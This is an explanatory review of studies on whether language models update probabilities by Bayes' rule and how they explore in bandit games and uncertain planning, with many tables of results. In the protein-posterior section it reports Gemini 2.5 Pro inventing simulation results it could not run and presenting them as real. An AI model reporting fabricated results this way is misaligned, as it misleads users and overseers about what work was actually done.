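Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 0.7 / 0.3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number, so the order of the chips makes no difference. For someone who follows the rule, the average probability after the next chip also equals the current probability, which mathematicians call the martingale property. If the probability of the mostly red bag is 0.70, a red chip, which has probability 0.58, would raise it to 0.845, and a blue chip, which has probability 0.42, would lower it to 0.50. The average is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.70.

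Researchers can use both properties to test a model without knowing its prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that in 2024 Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of the martingale property in experiments with synthetic data. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, notes that models' predictions also change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

### Learning which flights a user prefers

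*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests updating in a setting closer to everyday use. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user with hidden preferences. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where users also described in words the flights they wanted.

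Suppose a user chooses a nonstop flight of about 4 hours for $750 over a 7-hour flight with one stop for $370 and a 10-hour flight with two stops for $100. The user may want speed, dislike stops or even like high prices. In the next round, the user chooses a flight of 5 hours 5 minutes for $370 over one of 5 hours 20 minutes for $290. Both flights have one stop, so a dislike of stops alone cannot explain this choice.

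The ideal solution is a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Each user gives departure time, duration, number of stops and price a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, and the program starts by treating them as equally likely. Users always choose the flight that scores highest on their weights, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 for users who would have made it and 0 for the rest. After each choice, the program rules out the users who would have chosen differently and spreads the probability evenly over those who remain. It then averages their weights and recommends the flight that scores highest on the average.

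After each round, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
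| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of these models, from 2024 and early 2025, learned little or nothing after the first round. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which improved by 13 points, more than people did. A later summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), explains that models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

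Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to think step by step, replaced the descriptions with plain numbers, and extended the conversation to 30 rounds, but none of these changes helped much. Even when the prompt included the Bayesian program's estimate of the user's preferences, the model chose the right flight only 38% of the time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 48% when the model only rated the user's preferences and a program chose the flight from those ratings. So the model had trouble both learning the preferences and applying them.

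### Training on guesses instead of correct answers

The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 recorded conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version of the recordings, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

A model can learn from the program's recommendations even when they are wrong, because each guess depends only on the evidence so far and therefore shows what someone should conclude from it. A correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so nothing in the conversation explains it. In principle, a model could learn the same thing from correct answers, because over many users they occur with the right frequencies, but each one is a noisier example.

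All three models did better when trained on the guesses than when trained on the correct answers. After five rounds, Llama 3 8B was right 75% of the time when trained on guesses and 62% when trained on correct answers. Qwen2.5 7B was right 68% and 53% of the time, respectively. The next table shows Gemma 2 9B's results on flights and on two tasks it was not trained on.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
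|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

The reference for flights and hotels is the Bayesian program. Such a program is hard to write for shopping, where the products are real and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or a twin bed with drawers, so the reference there is a model trained directly on shopping conversations. Transfer to shopping matters most for practical use, because the method is only needed where an exact program is unavailable. The advantage of training on guesses over training on correct answers was smaller in shopping, and for Qwen it was only three points.

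The results were more mixed with 500 real people as users. The untrained models started out well, probably because most people have predictable wishes such as a low price, but they did not improve over the rounds. The trained models did improve, and those trained on guesses beat those trained on correct answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. All accuracies were lower than with simulated users because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The models trained on guesses handled this better than the Bayesian program, which permanently rules out a set of preferences after one inconsistent choice.

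### Inside the trained models

A model can make the same choices as a Bayesian program without forming or using the same beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained models to see whether they form and use those beliefs. Two of the original researchers took part in this reanalysis, which focuses on Gemma 2 9B.

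The researchers first counted how often each model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian program, whether or not the user wanted that flight. The model trained on guesses agreed 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers 69%. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice.

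The researchers then used probes, like those in the study by Yax and colleagues, to look for beliefs about the user's preferences in the networks. They found these beliefs in the middle layers of both trained models, but the model trained on guesses had beliefs closer to the Bayesian program's.

The researchers edited these beliefs to see whether they affected the recommendations. They mixed in the internal pattern typical of, for example, users who strongly prefer cheap flights, and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the program's would and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 on this test. The one trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance, so its recommendations seem to depend little on the beliefs the probes found.

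In another test, the researchers took the beliefs from the probes and let the Bayesian program's formula choose the flight.

| Agreement with the Bayesian program | Model's own choices | Formula applied to the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The formula hardly improved on the first model's choices, so the researchers call the model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. Its remaining errors come mainly from its beliefs, although imperfect probes may make those beliefs look less accurate than they are. The second model contained information about the user that its recommendations did not use.

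This strengthens the original result in one respect, since the training changed more than surface behaviour. But the edits had to cover many layers and positions to have any effect. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model could only update round by round, as the program does, and to 68% when it could only combine the evidence in one go. The model evidently does not follow either procedure exactly, and the researchers conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They studied only the flight task, so it is still unknown whether similar beliefs explain the transfer to hotels and shopping.

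### A Bayes problem with one numerical answer

In a textbook problem, the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, so the model only has to calculate the posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses such problems about invented proteins, so that models could not have memorized the answers.

In one example, a measurement of −1.466 comes from one of four equally likely proteins. Each protein's values follow a bell curve with a stated mean and variance. The likelihood of the measurement is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability of Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

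With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly but treated the evidence as favouring Xylocorein by less than 2 to 1, when the correct ratio is about 29 to 1. With reasoning on, it gave the correct probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

The main experiment had eight proteins and up to six measurements. All five models tested without reasoning ended up assigning the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did. Some of this gap arose because the models also chose which measurement to take next. With reasoning, three newer models came close to the exact posterior however many measurements they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal program. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers cut short when the model ran out of space.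 The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

A second environment was the game Twenty Questions, in which a model narrows down an animal through yes-or-no questions. There is no objective standard for how strongly "it swims" suggests an otter, so the researchers compared each model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgments of the individual answers. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

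Reasoning was not enough when the likelihood had no formula and had to be estimated by simulation. The next table shows the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave to one such problem.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
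| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini correctly proposed a simulation but had no tool to run one, and it reported invented results as if it had. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it used a rough approximation that assigned zero probability to two proteins whose true probabilities add up to 42%. Later evidence cannot correct this error under Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and came within about 0.015 of every posterior. Gemma 4 31B correctly identified that it could not run code and did not invent results.

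### Probabilities that do not fit together

Before testing updates, Filbry and colleagues checked whether models' probabilities obeyed the basic laws of probability. Suppose a model gives the only two possible outcomes of an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bettor who relied on those probabilities should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that together always return $1.00, which guarantees a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

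When the researchers asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book in nearly every test. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Models can evidently keep their probabilities consistent when the earlier ones are in the same conversation. A developer whose system spreads its questions over many conversations should therefore record the current probabilities and include them in each new conversation.

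Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found good consistency in GPT-5's answers to questions about the 2020 US election. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. It sometimes rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible, but it never made the mistake, which people do make, of rating them as more likely than each of them alone. These tests measure consistency at one moment, so a model could pass them all and still ignore new evidence.

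### Right direction, wrong amount

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. It found that among base models (those with only pretraining) of up to about 15 billion parameters, larger ones updated more coherently.

Researchers used short texts such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and measured how much the first sentence shifted the token probabilities from William Shakespeare to Jane Austen. They compared this with the shift that Bayes' rule requires given the model's own likelihoods. To measure those likelihoods, they put the author's name first and recorded the probability of the remark about social observers after each name. They scored each model by the correlation between the actual and required shifts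 over 6,460 cases. The score rose from 0.66 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion, and across all the models it rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

A correlation measures whether larger shifts occur where they should, but it ignores their overall size. A model whose shifts were always half the required size would still have a correlation of 1. For all the models tested, the shifts were too small. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's average shift in log odds was 46% of the required one. At that rate, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 91% would raise it only to about 74%. So although larger base models are more coherent than smaller ones, they still violate Bayes' rule.

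Models can revise a probability too little or too much. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models the results of up to 100 flips of a biased coin. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so 7 heads in 10 flips give 8 / 12, or 67%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

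Some of that overshooting may come from how the study measured the models' beliefs. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip, and the researchers used the token probability of "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. In the coin-flip experiments described earlier, instruction-tuned models put nearly all their token probability on the likelier side even when they could state the odds correctly. A model that gives "heads" a token probability of 99% may therefore still estimate the coin's bias at 67%.

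How well a model updates can also depend on the length of the interaction and on whether the model takes part in it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured updates in repeated games and found that Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later on. In a medical task, Samanta and colleagues found that models that replied to the patient as the symptoms came in judged the urgency less accurately than models that only read the same messages.

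### When the model has to work out the rule

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated errors in a model's probability estimates from errors in its choice of action. Their prompts contained a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in a separate conversation, made decisions under nine pairs of costs.

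When reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to losses in cases with no features or one. Losses appeared with three and five features, mostly because the probabilities were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made errors that led to losses even in the simplest cases, mainly because its actions did not fit its probabilities.

Some of the wrong probabilities may not be reasoning failures. In the researchers' data, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not say so. Suppose a new case has two of the five features. A model using this rule could compare it with all 50 past cases that had any two features, while a model matching the exact two features would find only about five. When the researchers scored the models against exact matching instead, the models' losses shrank, so some models had probably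 relied on a different but reasonable assumption about the data.

### Why the studies disagree

Reasoning seems to make the largest difference. Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so neither size nor age can explain the improvement. None of the models that Qiu, Imran, Samanta and their colleagues tested had a reasoning mode. Asking Gemma 2 9B to think step by step did not help it with the flight task, but it was a small model from 2024 that had not been trained to reason at length.

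The tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out. The protein prompts state every formula, so the model only has to calculate. In Sun and colleagues' tables, it has to infer how the features affect the outcome. In the flight task, it has to judge how well each of many possible sets of preferences explains a choice, then apply the result to new flights. Success on a textbook problem therefore shows that a model can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but not that it will identify the hypotheses and likelihoods when the prompt does not list them.

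None of these studies tested a 2026 reasoning model on the flight task, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their training would help such models. If the prompt described the 624 possible users, a model with a code tool could probably write the Bayesian program itself. Shopping would be the harder test, because no one can list the possible users.

### Reading a prior from repeated answers

Judging how a model revises a probability requires knowing the probability it started with. Filbry and colleagues stated this prior in their protein prompts, but researchers often want to know the prior a model brings to a question. One method, borrowed from psychology, is to ask the model repeatedly and feed each answer into the next question.

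For a coin, the researcher tells the model that 7 of 10 flips were heads and asks how many heads to expect in 100 flips. If the model answers 70, the researcher uses a program to simulate ten new flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, gives the model the result and asks again. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the answers will eventually follow its prior, whatever the first question was. The method is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used it on a language model and found answers concentrated at 0% and 100%, as if the model's prior favored coins that always land heads or always land tails.

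*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. The model may repeat the observed share instead of drawing at random, answering 70 for 7 heads in ten flips. The simulated flips would still vary, so the share would change from round to round until all ten flips landed the same way. After ten heads, the model would answer 100 and the program would simulate a coin that always lands heads, so every later answer would also be 100. The answers would therefore collect at 0% and 100% even though the model never held any belief about coins, a result Cui and Yu call a false prior.

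They also propose testing whether the final distribution depends on the starting value. If it does, it is not the model's prior. When the model repeats the observed share, the expected number of heads stays constant from one round to the next, so the chance of ending at all heads equals the share at the start. A series that starts with 7 heads in 10 ends at all heads 70% of the time, and one that starts with 2 heads in 10 does so 20% of the time.

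GPT-4o mini failed the test in this way. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did not depend on the starting point. Both Claude models' answers centred on a fair coin, and Llama's leaned towards tails. GPT-4o's series always ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, the only other place the series could get stuck.

Cui and Yu repeated the procedure with life expectancy. A model predicts how long a man of a given age will live, and the program then picks a new age at random between 1 and the prediction. All six models reached similar distributions from every starting age, and Cui and Yu conclude that the models were drawing their answers at random.

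That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A deterministic model that always gives the same prediction for the same age, such as 79 for every man under 70, would also pass, because the program's random ages would still erase the influence of the starting point. Similarly, GPT-4o's coin results did not depend on the starting point, but, as Cui and Yu acknowledge, they do not show that the model believes coins always land heads. Asking the identical question many times is a more direct check, because a model that gives the same answer every time is not drawing from a posterior.

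## Deciding when to gather more evidence

In most of the previous section's tests, the decision-maker didn't choose what evidence to gather. But doctors, shoppers and programmers often have to decide what to check next, and whether another check is worth the time or money.

The standard model of this decision is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after an old nickname for slot machines. Suppose a player faces two machines with unknown odds, and each play wins one coin or nothing. Exploration means playing a machine to learn its odds, and exploitation means playing the one that looks best so far. If each machine always paid the same amount, one try of each would be enough, but because payouts are random, the worse machine can look better after a few tries.

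### How a player gets stuck on the worse machine

Suppose a player wins 60% of the time on machine A and 40% of the time on machine B. The player tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, the player loses the first play on A and wins the first play on B. The player then always chooses B, because A's average stays at 0 unless it is tried again, and B's average can't return to 0 after a win.

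Regret is the expected winnings lost by not always playing the best machine. Each play of B adds 0.2 coins of regret, so playing B in 99 of 100 rounds gives a regret of 19.8 coins.

A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), adds a bonus to each machine's average. The bonus is C × √(ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the player has tried that machine, and C is a constant. Suppose that after 20 rounds A has won 0 of 1 plays and B has won 8 of 19. With C = 0.5, A scores 0 + 0.87 = 0.87 and B scores 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62, so the algorithm tries A again. A machine's bonus keeps growing with t while it goes unplayed, so UCB eventually tries every machine again.

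### From GPT-4 to newer models

In 2024, language models rarely explored well. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons, one with a 60% chance of winning and four with a 40% chance. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt that listed all earlier rounds, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after some early rounds. The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and what that button had won on average. The same prompt failed without the summary.

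Part of the trouble was with a deterministic task, finding the button with the highest average in a finished record of plays. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested models on this task alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long records, but GPT-5-mini was right every time. So an older model could have explored enough and still picked the wrong button from a raw list of plays. Newer models still had trouble when the best action depended on changing circumstances. In a text-based version of such a task, GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method that was right only about 70% of the time.

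Models have become better at arithmetic but still explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each delegated 50 arithmetic questions, choosing between two agents for each question. One agent was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the prompt summarised each agent's record. In most of the 30 runs per model, the model settled on one agent within a few questions and stayed with it, and in many runs that agent was the worse one. This did limited harm, because always choosing the worse agent gives only five fewer correct answers out of 50, on average, than always choosing the better one.

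Committing early can look like a good strategy when the first choice is right by luck. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model on a game in which they searched for gold on two planets, answering with a single token. When Planet X yielded gold 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%, all three models chose X in at least 95% of rounds at temperature 0. But they nearly always started with X, so the test doesn't show how they would have done if Y had been better. Raising the temperature to 2 made their choices more varied but didn't lead to useful exploration, and Gemini's wins fell from 74 to 50 per 100 rounds.

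The names of the options can also stop a model from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) included a deterministic version of the problem, in which three fields always yielded 75, 50 and 25, so trying each field once was enough to find the best. The fields had either meaningless names or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were sometimes swapped so that "Highest" was the worst field. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

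| | Meaningless names | Accurate names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | – | – |

Gemini mostly ignored the names of the fields, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where general knowledge pointed to the wrong item. Warning the models that the names might be misleading, and telling them to explore, made them try more options. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were accurate. Each result comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

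### Feedback in words

The bandit tests so far gave models their results as numbers or as a record of wins. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) used only sentences such as "You earned a token". In the main version, one slot machine won 65% of the time and the other 30%, and each model played 500 games of 25 rounds. The comparison included Thompson sampling, an algorithm that randomly draws a plausible win rate for each machine based on the results so far, then plays the machine with the highest rate drawn.

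| Player | Chose the best machine |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 51.1% |
| UCB | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% |
| Random choice | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% |
| Phi-2 | 25.4% |

These figures don't fit the game as described. Random choice between two machines should find the better one 50% of the time. The reported 31.8% is close to the average for random choice across games with two to five machines, which the study also included. Qwen3-4B's reported total of 11,150 tokens is impossible in practice, because always playing the 65% machine for 12,500 rounds would win about 8,125. The total is exactly 89.2% of 12,500, so it probably counts choices of the best machine instead of tokens. The ranking may still be right, but the size of Qwen3-4B's lead over the algorithms is doubtful.

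Lim and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B did worse than its smaller relative because it overthought the task, since it took unusually long and kept trying to reason when the prompt asked only for a number. But their experiment suppressed written reasoning and never compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so it can't show that longer thinking does harm. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compared models with and without thinking. Thinking made them choose little-known options more often to learn about them, and when the odds were fixed, they explored about as much as people. When the odds drifted over time, they still explored less effectively than people.

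### Collecting evidence and drawing the conclusion

A player can do badly at a bandit game by collecting the wrong evidence or by misreading it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that measures these two errors separately. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player knows these odds but not which button is biased. After 2 to 15 presses, which earn nothing, the player names a button and gains 100 points if right or loses 100 if wrong. In each round, some buttons may be unavailable, which forces the player to choose a second-best option.

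Every button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. By Bayes' rule, a red light from button C raises the probability that C is biased to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%, and a green light lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5) = 6%. The ideal player always presses the available button most likely to be biased, and names the most likely button at the end of the game. This strategy succeeds in 42% of games with two presses and 83% of games with 15, or 68% on average.

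To separate the two skills, the researchers took each player's presses and calculated how often an ideal conclusion from them would have been right. The gap between this figure and 68% is the loss from poorly chosen presses, and the rest of the shortfall comes from the player's conclusion. For people, an ideal conclusion would have been right 66.5% of the time, but the conclusions they drew were right about 61% of the time.

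Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400. Eight reasoning models played at both low and high reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with losses in percentage points.

| | Loss from presses | Loss from conclusion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
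| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 7.6 | 8.8 | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 4.8 | 2.5 | 61% |

People and reasoning models reached similar scores in different ways. People chose their presses almost ideally but often drew the wrong conclusion, while models at high effort gathered worse evidence but drew better conclusions from it. Across the eight models, high effort cut the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort the difference could be due to chance.

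Some of the models' wasted presses were on unavailable buttons, which the human players' screen did not let them press. Leaving out games with such presses hardly changes the pattern, with improvements of 10.4 and 3.9 points.

### How reasoning turned beliefs into choices

The researchers also fitted a formula to each player's behaviour. In a simplified version that leaves out favourite buttons and uneven memory, the chance of naming a button is proportional to its probability raised to a power κ. Suppose the four probabilities are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. At κ = 0, the player ignores these probabilities and names the most likely button 25% of the time. At κ = 1 it names that button 60% of the time, and at κ = 3 about 96%. The ideal player always names it. High reasoning effort raised κ, so the models' final answers followed the evidence more closely. It also made their memory more even, whereas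 at low effort some models gave too much weight to early or late presses.

One game shows how gpt-oss-20b's answer can change with reasoning effort. After 15 presses, button C had shown red in 5 of 7 presses, A in 3 of 4, and B and D in 1 of 2 each. At low effort, the model's reasoning mentioned only C's first two reds, and it named C. At high effort, it counted every press, found that A had the highest share of red, and correctly named A. Bayes' rule gives A a 44% probability of being the right answer, compared with 29% for C.

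However, comparing shares of red is unreliable. A button that gave red on its only press has a higher share than one that gave red on 9 of 10 presses, but the evidence for the second is about 22 times as strong. The model got the right answer here with a rule that would fail in other games.

More thinking was also not enough to correct the models' choices of which button to press. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per press and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet its final answers improved more than its presses. After up to 15 presses, GPT-5's final choice at high effort had an average probability of 80% of being the biased button, compared with only 61% for the button it chose to press. So the model often identified the most likely button and then pressed a different one. The experiment used a single set of odds, and the gap might be larger or smaller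 with others.

### When another check is not worth its cost

Guiomar and colleagues fixed the number of presses, so their results do not show whether reasoning affects when a model stops collecting evidence. The ideal player's scores can still be used to work out when stopping is best. A right answer gains 100 points and a wrong one loses 100, so each percentage point of accuracy adds 2 points to the expected score. Going from 8 presses to 9 raises the ideal success rate from 69.3% to 72.0%, which adds 5.4 points. A tenth press raises it by another 2.4 percentage points, which adds 4.8 points. If the game deducted 5 points per press and the player had to set the number in advance, nine would be best. A player who could decide along the way would do better by stopping early when the evidence was clear.

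*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example of a model choosing when to stop gathering evidence. The model could pay to inspect any of 14 options before picking one. Before training, it inspected all 14 at a total cost of 134, then picked an option worth 93.29, for a net loss of 40.71. That option had led since the first few inspections, so the later ones only added fees. After training, the model stopped after eight inspections costing 27, picked the same option and gained 66.29. A single pair of runs can't show how often training produces this improvement.

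In longer tasks, models often seem to stop gathering evidence too early. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analysed 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview in environments whose rules the model had to discover. In 38 of them, the model had explored too little and settled for a poor strategy. Models differ a lot in how thoroughly they explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 found about 90% of the important features of three unfamiliar environments when told to explore freely, and GPT-4.1 found about half. Exploring first raised Claude's success rate on later tasks by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0.

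### What training to explore achieved

Prompts that summarise the history or ask for exploration help in simple games, but whoever writes the summary has to know what to include. Training can also teach models to explore. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on models' own written reasoning. The models then explored more, and their actions more closely matched what they could work out.

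*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 50-round bandit games and tested them on 300-round games. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB calculations, and others earned a reward whenever they made the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with five machines. The last column gives the share of games in which the player never chose the best machine again after round 50.

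| Player | Chose the best machine | Abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 81% | 6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 86% | 8% |
| UCB itself | 81% | 3% |

Training raised the average but also made the models more likely to give up on the best machine. The table covers only 64 games per player, so 8% means five games. One possible cause is that the model rewarded for matching UCB usually cited, in its written reasoning, a version of the formula in which the bonus depends only on how often the player has tried that machine, not on the total number of rounds. With that version, machine A's score in the earlier example would stay at 0.42 however long the game lasted, and the player would keep choosing B at 0.62. A player following this rule wins more in many games because it wastes fewer plays, but it can't recover as well from a bad start.

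### Planning when the same action can end differently

An action in a bandit game changes only what the player knows and wins, while an action in planning also changes what the player can do next. If every move works, stacking blocks into a given arrangement is deterministic, so a planner can check the whole list of moves in advance. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) made each move fail 20% of the time and leave the blocks where they were. A fixed list of eight moves then has only a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of running without a failure, so the planner has to check the result of each move and repeat any that fail.

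Many planning systems use tree search. A language model suggests actions, the system tries out sequences of them, and it returns to the branches that led to good results. One such system, RAP, prompts the model several times to predict an action's outcome and keeps only the most frequent prediction. Deng and colleagues use a choice between two stocks to show the problem with this method. The first stock always earns 0.9, and the second earns 1 with 60% probability and nothing otherwise. RAP treats the second stock as if it always earned 1 and chooses it, although its expected value is only 0.6.

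For each action, PlanU instead stores a set of possible returns, called quantiles. With ten equally weighted values, the second stock would have four 0s and six 1s. At the start, all of an action's values equal the probability that the language model gives to the action's wording. Each trial then moves them towards the returns that occurred. To choose which action to try next, PlanU averages each action's values and adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations, which shrinks as PlanU repeats the action. Like UCB's bonus, this steers the search towards less familiar options.

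The next table shows how often three methods using Llama 3.1 8B completed block-stacking tasks in which moves could fail. The minimum number of moves needed ranged from two to eight, depending on the task.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35% | 24% | 12% | 1% |
| RAP | 95% | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| PlanU | 100% | 84% | 52% | 24% |

The gain was smaller with a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the eight-move tasks, PlanU and RAP both succeeded 20% of the time. In planning trips with random flight and train delays, PlanU completed 38% of the required elements, compared with 23% for the next-best system. In online shopping with slow connections, it succeeded in 50% of tasks, compared with 30%, but there were only ten tasks.

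The stock example doesn't require a full set of possible returns, since an ordinary average of the outcomes would also give 0.6. Deng and colleagues therefore tested PlanU with averages in place of quantiles. In a simulated kitchen where chopping sometimes failed, only the full version found the best way to make a tomato and lettuce salad. In a simulated household task, the version with averages succeeded but learned more slowly. By default, PlanU chooses actions by their average return, so storing the spread of returns does not make it avoid risky ones.

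PlanU learns the odds by repeatedly acting in the environment during its search. This works in a simulation that can restart after each attempt. An agent that books real flights can't try the same booking many times to see how often it fails, so it would need to get the odds from a simulator or past records.

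## Forecasting events that have not happened yet

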